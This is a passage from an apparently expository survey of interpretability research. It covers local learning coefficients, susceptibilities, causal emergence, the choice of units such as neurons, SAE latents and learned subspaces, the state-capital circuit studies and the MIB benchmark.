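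Their main measure is the local learning coefficient (LLC), written $\lambda$. Take all settings of the weights near the trained ones that raise the loss by less than $\epsilon$. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks roughly as

$$V(\epsilon) \propto \epsilon^{\lambda}$$

Three invented losses, each with two weights $u$ and $v$ whose trained values are 0, give different coefficients:

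| Loss | What remains of the region when $\epsilon$ halves | $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|
| $u^2 + v^2$ | 50% | 1 |
| $(u+v)^2$ | 71% | 1/2 |
| $u^4$ | 84% | 1/4 |

In the second row, raising $u$ and lowering $v$ by the same amount has no effect, so the data constrain only one direction. In the third, $v$ has no effect and the loss is especially flat along $u$. A steeper loss such as $100(u^2 + v^2)$ still has a coefficient of 1, because its region, though 100 times smaller, also halves when $\epsilon$ does. The LLC therefore depends on how many directions the data constrain and on the shape of the loss along them, but not on the loss's overall scale. Researchers treat a lower value as a sign of a simpler solution. *Patterning* (2026) explains that when two solutions have the same loss, Bayesian inference favours the one with the lower coefficient.

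Nobody can measure this volume directly in a space with millions of dimensions, so researchers draw samples. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) starts at the trained weights $w^*$ and takes many small steps. Each step moves downhill on a batch of data, adds random noise, and pulls the weights slightly back towards $w^*$. The estimate is

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\text{average loss of the samples} - \text{loss at } w^*\big)$$

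where $n\beta$ sets how strongly the sampling favours a low loss. If the loss is $u^2$ and the pull is negligible, the samples have an average loss of $1/(2n\beta)$, so the estimate is 1/2, the correct value for one constrained direction. If the loss is $100u^2$, the samples stay ten times closer to the start and their average loss is the same.

The estimate also depends on the sampler's settings. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) describes a common practice of choosing them by looking for a range of step sizes over which the estimate hardly changes. For the small transformers in that study, estimation took about one hour per training run on a specialised chip. *From Global to Local* (2025) compares samplers on networks with up to about 100 million parameters whose true coefficients are known, and finds that samplers with adaptive step sizes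 do best. The networks are purely linear, so good results on them do not guarantee accurate estimates for transformers.

### Following heads through training

An LLC for the whole network cannot show which parts are changing. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) therefore restricted it in two ways. To measure one attention head, they sampled only that head's weights and held all others fixed. To measure what the head had learned about one kind of data, they computed the loss on that data alone. They used a two-layer transformer with eight attention heads per layer, no MLPs and 3 million parameters.

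The heads' local learning coefficients (LLCs) were similar early in training and later diverged. When the researchers clustered the heads by how their LLCs changed over training, the clusters matched the types they had assigned from the heads' behaviour. These types included induction heads and multigram heads, which help predict common combinations of a few tokens. In the second layer, heads that had memorised more combinations had higher LLCs, and heads with simple algorithms had lower ones. This supports interpreting the LLC as a measure of complexity.

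The two induction heads had almost the same coefficient at the end of training, but one had a clearly higher coefficient on computer code. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues predicted that this head had specialised in patterns common in code. Ablation supported the prediction, since removing this head harmed performance most on text with more punctuation and special characters.

They also report a previously unknown circuit. They measured the heads' LLCs on text generated by a one-layer transformer, which can predict only simple multigrams. Partway through training, the LLCs for this text began to fall in the first layer's multigram heads and to rise in the second layer. The researchers took this as a sign that heads in both layers had begun to work together on more complex multigrams, and found further evidence with other interpretability methods. The model they studied was very small, though,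 and the finding rests partly on those other methods. The main drawback of the LLC is that every combination of head, dataset and checkpoint needs its own sampling run.

### Comparison with a circuit in Pythia-1B

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, tested whether these measures agree with a circuit in a larger model. The model's task was to predict the right closing bracket in nested sequences such as "( [ ] )". Using interventions alone, they found a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 heads and MLPs. They then measured the loss around each of the 144 components at 154 checkpoints.

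The standard sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size, so the sampled networks no longer made the same predictions as the original. A pull toward the original weights strong enough to prevent this outweighed the data, so the estimate reflected only the pull. Ji and colleagues instead restricted the samples to a region where the model's predictions stayed nearly the same.

At the final checkpoint, the LLCs of all 144 components correlated fairly well with the effects of ablating them (rank correlation 0.64). For brackets in natural text, where the researchers had not identified a circuit, the correlation was only 0.16.

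Ji and colleagues also found that, between checkpoints, changes in the total curvature of the loss around a component correlated with changes in the effect of ablating it, with a median correlation of 0.51. But the correlation with the median ablation effect across all components was almost as high, at 0.50, so most of the agreement reflects a trend across the whole model. A count of constrained directions, which is closer to the LLC, was more specific to each component. Changes in this count had a correlation of 0.47 with changes in the ablation effect for components outside the circuit, but only 0.09 for those inside it. They explain that a circuit component becomes more important by growing stronger along directions that the data already constrain, which leaves the count unchanged.

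It is also unclear how much the LLC measures beyond ordinary curvature. Within the permitted region, the next term after curvature in the expansion of the loss contributed only about 0.03% of the estimate at one typical setting. But the standard sampler leaves this region, and its estimates, unlike any of the local measures, tracked how well a probe could read the distance to the last unclosed bracket.

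The usual estimates may therefore contain information about learning without describing the immediate surroundings of the trained weights, which the theory assumes they describe. This makes the theoretical explanation of the 2024 results less certain, but it does not overturn the results themselves, which came from a much smaller model and had support from ablation.

### Susceptibilities

A magnet's susceptibility is the rate at which its magnetisation changes when someone applies a weak magnetic field. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) define a counterpart for networks, with a small change in the data instead of a field. Suppose computer code replaces a fraction $h$ of the ordinary text. For a component $C$, such as an attention head, let $\phi_C$ be the rise in loss when only that component's weights move away from their trained values. The susceptibility is

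$$\chi = \frac{1}{n\beta}\,\frac{\partial \langle \phi_C \rangle}{\partial h}\bigg|_{h=0} = -\,\text{Cov}(\phi_C,\, \Delta L)$$

Here $\langle \phi_C \rangle$ is an average over samples near the trained weights, and $\Delta L$ is the loss on code minus the loss on ordinary text. The covariance on the right measures how the two quantities vary together from sample to sample, so researchers can estimate the response without retraining the model.

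Researchers can also compute a susceptibility for a single token in its context, with $\Delta L$ as the loss on that token minus the average loss. In a simplified example, three samples of a head's weights raise the overall loss by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. If $\Delta L$ for some token is 0, 0.3 and 0.6 on these samples, the covariance is 0.02 and the susceptibility is −0.02. Changes that damage the head also make this token harder to predict, so the head seems to support the prediction. If $\Delta L$ is 0.2, 0.1 and 0 instead, the susceptibility is about +0.007, and the head seems to suppress the token.

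Each token therefore has one number per head. Baker and colleagues calculated these numbers for many tokens in the same 3-million-parameter transformer and looked for the main patterns of variation. The largest pattern accounted for 95% of the variance in the first layer and 99% in the second. It was uniform across heads and seemed to reflect where words begin and end. The next pattern accounted for only 1.8% and 0.4%, but it separated the induction heads and the earlier heads that work with them from all the others. The same separation appeared in models trained from four different seeds.

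Earlier studies had already identified these heads, so this result validates the method without revealing a new circuit. The pattern accounts for less than 2% of the variance, so someone who did not know the circuit might have overlooked it. The token measurements took 800 GPU-hours for the four small models. Covering all heads at a single checkpoint cost about $2,000 for Pythia-410M and $5,000 for Pythia-1.4B.

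Susceptibilities have since pointed to structure that circuit research had not described. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) plotted tokens so that those with similar susceptibilities in the same small model lay close together. During training, spaces that followed other spaces separated from the main group and formed what the researchers call a "spacing fin". Spaces preceded by more spaces tended to lie further out along the fin. The researchers infer that the model counts spaces, possibly with many heads at once, in which case a search for a small circuit could miss the mechanism. They don't have a complete explanation of how the model does this, and the fin's prominence probably depends on how the tokenizer handles spaces.

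Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, studied 780,000 tokens in context in Pythia-14M. They connected tokens with similar susceptibilities and found 510 clusters with few connections to the rest, much as other researchers look for modules among neurons that are active together. Asterisks used for multiplication fell into different clusters from asterisks used to mark italics. Different letters used as variables after a multiplication sign fell into the same cluster.

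Of these clusters, 259 (50.8%) matched an SAE latent from Pythia-70M. The others are not necessarily new structure, because the two sets of results come from different models, and each token belongs to at most one cluster but can activate several latents. The clusters are also groups of tokens, not parts of the network, so finding the mechanism behind each one would require further work.

The evidence on larger models is mixed. Clusters from Pythia-14M stayed coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, but clustering the larger models directly produced only 241 to 358 clusters. Larger models probably learn more patterns, so the method may be missing some of them. Gordon and colleagues suggest that sampling becomes harder and distances noisier as models grow. The problems that Ji and colleagues found with the sampler could also affect susceptibilities, which come from the same kind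 of samples.

Researchers have also begun to use susceptibilities in reverse, choosing changes to the training data that should produce a desired change inside the model. *Patterning* develops this idea, and *Patterning in Practice* (2026) applies it to biases in reward models, which score the outputs of other models during training. These experiments can provide stronger evidence than clusters because the predicted change might not appear.

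### Effective information and causal emergence

To use an LLC for one head or a susceptibility, a researcher must already have chosen the components. The theory of causal emergence, which Erik Hoel and colleagues introduced in 2013, proposes a way to choose the level itself. It favours the level at which causes best determine their effects, as measured by effective information (EI). To calculate EI, a researcher sets the system to each of its states equally often, lets it run for one step, and measures how much the starting state reveals about the next one:

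$$EI = H(\text{average of the rows}) - \text{average of } H(\text{row})$$

Each row of the transition matrix gives the probabilities of the next state from one starting state. $H$ is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits.

Suppose a system has four states. From A, B or C, it moves to one of these three at random, while D always leads to D. Treating A, B and C as a single state gives a smaller matrix:

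$$\begin{pmatrix} 1/3 & 1/3 & 1/3 & 0 \\ 1/3 & 1/3 & 1/3 & 0 \\ 1/3 & 1/3 & 1/3 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

In the detailed description, the average of the rows has an entropy of 2 bits and the individual rows have a mean entropy of 1.19 bits, so the EI is the difference, 0.81 bits. In the coarse description, each state determines the next, and the EI is 1 bit. Under the theory, the coarse level is therefore the better description, and the gain of 0.19 bits is called causal emergence.

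This gain depends entirely on how often the researcher sets the system to each state. She starts it in D a quarter of the time at the detailed level, but half the time at the coarse level, where D is one of two states. If she keeps it at a quarter, the coarse description also gives 0.81 bits and the gain disappears. More generally, merging states cannot increase the information if the starting frequencies stay the same. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023) reports the objection that there is no empirical reason to prefer equal frequencies to any others. It also cites the philosopher Joe Dewhurst's argument that the theory describes better causal explanations, not new causal powers. Dewhurst's argument is less of a problem for a researcher who only wants a useful level of description.

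Marrow, Michaud and Hoel (2020), in *Examining the causal structures of deep neural networks using information theory*, applied effective information (EI) to feedforward networks. They perturbed the input to a layer evenly across its possible values and measured how much information about the perturbation reached the layer's output. From this they tracked how sensitive each layer's connections were to changes and how often different changes led to the same result. Layers developed differently during training.

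The study tracks layers that the architecture already defines, so it does not use EI to choose between levels such as neurons and modules. Its measurements describe a layer's connections as a whole and do not identify a mechanism that researchers could compare with a circuit. A high EI is not always desirable. A layer that copies two on-off inputs has an EI of 2 bits, while one that detects whether both are on has only 0.81 bits, because three of the four possible inputs lead to the same output. A network that classifies images also has to discard information by giving different inputs the same output.

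Using EI to choose a level would take a lot of computation. Twenty on-off neurons have more than a million joint states, and there are 115,975 ways to divide ten neurons into groups. For continuous activations, *Neural Information Squeezer for Causal Emergence* (2022) approximates EI by treating a network's prediction error as random noise and spreading the inputs evenly between $-L$ and $L$. The result depends on $L$. If a layer copies its inputs with a small, fixed amount of noise, doubling $L$ adds about one bit of EI per input. Spreading inputs evenly over a wide range can also put a network into states it never enters in normal use.

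Hoel revised the theory in *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025). He lists the original version's reliance on EI among its unresolved problems and argues that it underestimates causal emergence.

*Greater than the parts* (Mediano, Rosas and colleagues, 2021) summarises a rival definition of emergence that does not require merging states. Under this definition, information about a system's future is emergent if no part provides it separately. Suppose two on-off units change at random, except that they stay equal if they start equal and different if they start different. Neither unit alone reveals anything about the next state, but together they reveal whether the units will be equal, which is one bit of emergent information. If a researcher instead describes the same system by the state of the first unit and whether the two units are equal, the second variable predicts its own future and nothing is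 emergent. The result therefore depends on which parts the researcher chooses.

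## Choosing a level and its observables for a given question

The researcher's question is a better starting point for choosing a level than effective information, which does not settle the choice. A researcher who wants to correct a fact that a model gets wrong may only need to know which layer to change. To explain how the model recalls the fact, the researcher has to study smaller parts and work out what each one does.

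Mueller and colleagues distinguish three goals: explaining a behaviour, testing a hypothesis about how the network produces it, and finding where an ability resides in order to edit it. Whatever the goal, good units are few in number (sparsity), account for a wide range of inputs (generality), affect little besides the behaviour in question (selectivity) and stay true to the original network (faithfulness). Researchers seldom measure selectivity because they assume that a small, faithful set of units will also be selective. Mueller and colleagues think this assumption needs checking. It can be checked by ablating the units and testing the network on unrelated tasks, as in the search for modules.

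Explanation, hypothesis testing and editing each add a requirement. An explanation must use units that people can understand. This matters less in testing a hypothesis, because the hypothesis already specifies what the units should mean, and the researcher measures whether interventions have the predicted effects. For editing, the main measure is whether the edit works. But retraining every weight might give the most effective edit and still damage other abilities, so researchers should use sparsity and generality to choose between edits that work about equally well.

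### Size, bottlenecks and cost

Smaller units tend to be more selective, but there are more of them to search. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, 144 attention heads and 36,864 hidden neurons, so patching every neuron separately takes 256 times as many runs as patching every head. Testing every pair of neurons would take about 680 million runs. There are infinitely many directions, so researchers need a way to choose which ones to test, such as learning them through training.

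A whole layer is a causal bottleneck, because everything that affects the output passes through it. If a researcher replaces a layer's entire output on "The Colosseum is in" with its output on "The Louvre is in", the model answers "Paris". The same happens at every layer, so the researcher learns nothing about how the model finds the answer. Replacing the output at one token position at a time is more informative and can narrow the search for smaller units. A head or neuron is not a bottleneck, since information can bypass it through the residual stream.

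Neurons and heads take part in the network's computation by definition, while SAE latents and learned subspaces come from separate training that may find things the network does not use. Mueller and colleagues say that good SAE latents are typically easier to interpret than neurons, but they doubt that anyone can yet measure this reliably. They recommend starting with single directions for explanations and using larger subspaces to test hypotheses, and they consider whole layers sufficient for some edits.

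They rate neurons poorly for explanation, but they use "neuron" to mean any entry of an activation vector. In the agreement experiment, hidden neurons gave far smaller circuits than output entries did, which is a reason to try hidden neurons before learning new units.

| Unit | Informative observables | What they can establish | Known failure | Suitable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer | Effect of patching one position | Where the needed information is | Mixes many properties | Narrowing a search, some edits |
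| Attention head | Attention pattern, output, ablation effect | What moves between positions | Other heads compensate | Predicting copying, comparing models |
| Hidden neuron | Activation, output weights, indirect effect | Which native parts an answer depends on | Responds to unrelated properties | Predicting and editing single behaviours |
| SAE or transcoder latent | Activation, reconstruction error, reappearance across seeds | Which properties may be present, without a prior guess | Gaps from absorption | Exploring, monitoring with other checks |
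| Learned subspace | Interchange intervention accuracy on new inputs and on a random network | Whether a proposed variable fits | The map can supply the variable itself | Predicting the effect of a change |
| Weight subcomponent | Causal importance, output under damaging masks | Which weights a computation needs | High cost, little evidence beyond small models | Editing |
| Module | Double dissociation index | Whether two abilities are separable | Depends on how the researcher divides the network | Predicting side effects of edits, comparing models |
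| Head or whole network | Local learning coefficient, susceptibility | When organisation changes in training | Unreliable sampling, no mechanism | Comparing checkpoints |

### From a measurement to a mechanism

A researcher who has chosen a unit can still claim more than the measurements show. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* proposes checks, drawn partly from neuroscience, that researchers can repeat and revise as results come in.

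One approach is to treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis. In the prefrontal cortex, researchers could still read task variables from population activity after excluding the individually selective neurons. Anyone who studied only the selective neurons would have missed this. The paper recommends testing neighbouring levels, though not every level. If one neuron seems to explain a behaviour, a researcher can check whether the rest of the layer carries the same information, and if a subspace seems to explain it, whether a few neurons are enough.

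Researchers also have to distinguish information that is present in a network from information that the network uses. Many parts of the human visual system carry information about an object's category, but only some of these signals predict how people categorise it. In a network, researchers can use interventions to test whether information is used. The distinction matters less for monitoring, because a monitor can work with any signal that reliably accompanies the behaviour. But if the model does not use that signal, it may stop predicting the behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.

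Even when an intervention shows that the output depends on a unit, several accounts of the unit's role may fit the result. The researcher therefore needs to state what operation the unit performs, then predict which later quantities should change and which should not.

The roles must also fit together, as an experiment on mice illustrates. While a mouse waits to move, neural activity in both halves of a motor area predicts the movement. Each half might maintain this activity by itself, or the two might hold redundant copies or depend on each other. When researchers briefly silenced one half, the activity was disturbed but quickly recovered, whereas when they silenced both, it had not recovered by the end of the waiting period. Either half can therefore maintain the activity and help restore it in the other. The researchers needed both experiments to establish this, just as finding backup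 heads in a transformer may require ablating several heads together.

Last, the researcher checks what stays the same across inputs, training runs and models, and may go back and choose a different unit as a result.

### Naming a state's capital from one of its cities

Two groups have studied the same behaviour using different units. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model completes it with "Austin". It might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised the answer from similar sentences.

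Lindsey and colleagues replaced the model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, traced the latents that led to the answer, and grouped latents with related meanings by hand. In the resulting graph, a group for Dallas activates a group for Texas, which then leads to the answer together with a group for "capital". They concluded that the model reasons in two steps but also uses a shortcut.

They tested this by intervening in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas group but hardly affected the group that makes the model name a capital. The model then answered with other state capitals. When they suppressed the Texas group and activated latents for California, which they had found with a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". In some similar swaps, the new place was not a US state, and they had to activate its latents more strongly. They suggest that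 such places fit less naturally into this circuit.

Arora and colleagues repeated the study with hidden neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using 50 questions of this kind. For the Dallas question, they found 257 neurons that each accounted for at least 0.5% of the sum of the five highest logits. They chose 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, which match the groups found in Claude.

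| | Transcoder latents | Hidden neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
| Units available | 30 million learned latents | 458,752 native neurons |
| Intermediate step | A group of Texas latents | Two Texas neurons |
| Left unexplained | Reconstruction errors, attention patterns | Attention patterns, most of the 257 neurons |
| Suppressing the "say a capital" group | Answers that are not capitals | Answers that are not capitals |
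| Further test of the state | Replacing Texas with California gives "Sacramento" | Suppressing Texas gives other states' capitals |

The matching groups are weaker evidence than they seem, because Arora and colleagues knew the earlier result when they chose 23 neurons out of 257. Some neurons' descriptions also fit their group names only loosely. The two "Dallas" neurons respond mainly to Houston and to various places in Texas, so they may already carry information about the state. One "say Austin" neuron responds to words ending in "un".

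The steering results are better evidence. Arora and colleagues multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4, and every group except "state" changed the top answer in the expected way. The "state" group may have failed because other neurons compensated, or because the model no longer needs the general idea of a state once it has identified Texas. On most of the 50 questions, rescaling a single "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state, so one native unit can have a consistent effect on many prompts. By comparison, the transcoder method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

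The transcoder study tests the intermediate step more strongly. Suppressing Texas should change the answer to another capital, but it could be any of them, whereas inserting California should change it to Sacramento. Both studies also used interventions stronger than removal, such as setting activations to a negative multiple of their normal value. These experiments show that the units can control the answer, but not how much they usually contribute to it.

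The choice of output measure affects which of these units a search finds. If Arora and colleagues had used the logit of "Austin" minus the logit of "Sacramento", a neuron that promotes all capitals equally would have scored zero. Subtracting the logit of "Texas" instead would have revealed that neuron but could have hidden one that raises the logits of both words. A researcher should therefore choose which wrong answer to subtract according to the step she wants to study.

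### A test that could rule out a level

The California swap leaves one ambiguity. If the swapped units held the answer "Sacramento" instead of the state, the model would also say "Sacramento". Questions with a different second step can separate these possibilities. Suppose a researcher runs the model on "The capital of the state containing Oakland is", saves the activations of the units she thinks hold the state, and inserts them while the model answers two other questions:

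| What the units hold | "The largest city in the state containing Dallas is" | "The county containing Dallas is" |
|---|---|---|
| The city | Los Angeles | Alameda |
| The state | Los Angeles | Dallas |
| The answer | Sacramento | Sacramento |
| Nothing that affects the output | Houston | Dallas |

Swapping the units should change the first answer to "Los Angeles" and leave the second unchanged only if those units hold the state. The researcher could repeat the swap for many pairs of cities and report the share of swaps that give both predicted answers.

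She should then make the same swap at neighbouring levels. If swapping the neurons fails but swapping a learned subspace at the same layer and position works, even on cities that weren't used to learn the subspace, then the model has usable information about the state, but the chosen neurons are the wrong units for it. If the subspace works equally well on a copy of the model with random weights, its success is little evidence of what the model has learned. If the neurons work for Dallas but fail for most other cities, they may still be useful for editing that one answer, but they don't explain how the model names capitals in general.

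### Neurons, latents and subspaces on the same tasks

Researchers have usually tested different units on different tasks, which makes the results hard to compare. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which keeps the tasks, models and pairs of inputs the same across tests. One part of the benchmark uses interchange interventions, which replace units' values on one input with their values from another, to test whether the units hold a proposed variable. For example, adding 17 and 25 requires carrying a one, while adding 30 and 47 does not. If certain units hold the carried digit, replacing their values during "17 + 25" with those from "30 + 47" should make the model answer 32 instead of 42.

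The benchmark compares subspaces learned by distributed alignment search (DAS) with SAE latents, principal components (the directions in which activations vary most) and single entries of the activation vector. For all of these except DAS, a learned mask selects which units to swap. A further baseline swaps the whole vector. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, give these interchange intervention accuracies for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets:

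| Units | Country of a city | Position of the right option in a multiple-choice question | Carried digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned subspace (DAS) | 58% (64%) | 77% (91%) | 54% (65%) |
| Single entries | 53% (59%) | 66% (73%) | 47% (58%) |
| SAE latents | 50% (57%) | 58% (65%) | 38% (55%) |
| Principal components | 48% (54%) | 53% (74%) | 37% (56%) |
| Whole vector | 47% (53%) | 46% (68%) | 35% (45%) |

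Learned subspaces usually rank highest, and SAE latents do no better than single entries. One exception to this ranking is the carried digit in Gemma 2 2B, where the best layer reaches 35% with a learned subspace and 43% to 44% with single entries, latents or principal components.

DAS has an advantage because it builds its subspace to maximise the accuracy that the benchmark measures, while the SAEs were trained without information about the variable. The ranking is therefore a good guide for testing an existing hypothesis, but a weaker one for discovering what a model represents. The single entries come from the residual stream, which has no privileged basis, so their scores are also weak evidence about hidden neurons. The benchmark does not compare the units that the two studies of state capitals used.

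In the 2025 shared task, a competition based on the benchmark, one team added nonlinear functions to DAS. This raised average accuracy on the variable for a city's country from 58% to 70%, and accuracy at the best layer from 64% to 79%. For the carried digit, the one nonlinear version with a reported score did no better than DAS. Arad and colleagues warn that nonlinear methods may learn the variable themselves instead of finding it in the model, and call for more controls.

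The benchmark also scores circuits, with separate scores for two questions that researchers often confuse: which parts of a model help with a task, and which parts explain the model's behavior, including parts that hurt its performance. For the first question, it averages faithfulness over circuits of different sizes, which rewards circuits that do the task better than the full model. For the second, it averages how far each circuit's faithfulness is from 1. A circuit with a faithfulness of 1.3 raises the first score but counts as an error of 0.3 in the second.

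One method in the shared task scored 2.43 on the first measure for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, so its circuits preferred the right name far more strongly than the full model does. No method was best on both measures across the tasks.

### Whether there is one right level

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues call the question of the right basic unit "hotly debated". Some researchers expect to find one true set of units. Arora and colleagues refer to a "true feature basis" whose properties are still poorly understood, and recommend fully exploring neurons before assuming something more complicated. Lindsey and colleagues hypothesise that features are the basic units of computation in a model, much as cells are in organisms, though they admit their notion of a feature is still fuzzy. The latents that reappear across training runs give some support to the idea of one true set. If researchers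 found such a set, they could reuse each other's results without translating between units.

Others hold that the right level depends on the purpose, as the survey of goals and criteria by Mueller and colleagues suggests. Researchers have not so far found canonical units in SAEs, which fits this view, as do the benchmark results. DAS does well by learning a new subspace for each variable, so its success is not evidence for one set of units that serves every question. However, a researcher could defend almost any choice of units by adjusting the purpose afterwards. To guard against this, the researcher could state the question and a test that the units could fail before looking at the results.

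If there is one true set of units, researchers should find the same units whichever method they use, and those units should work well for explanation, editing and monitoring. If the right level depends on the purpose, the best units for one of these uses should often do poorly at another. The benchmark cannot show which view is right, because it scores units only by the effects of interventions and does not test how well people understand them or how reliably they work as monitors.

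Supporters of Marr's scheme, including He, Achterberg and colleagues, urge researchers to study several levels together. In the state-capital studies, for example, a list of 257 neurons does not show whether the model first identifies the state, so a researcher needs a proposed algorithm to know what to test. But the algorithm alone does not show which neurons to change, or whether a shortcut would still produce "Austin" after the change. Studying several levels takes more work, and the researcher must also show by intervention that the descriptions match. This approach is compatible with either of the other views, because even knowing the true basic units would not be enough to reveal the algorithm they carry out.
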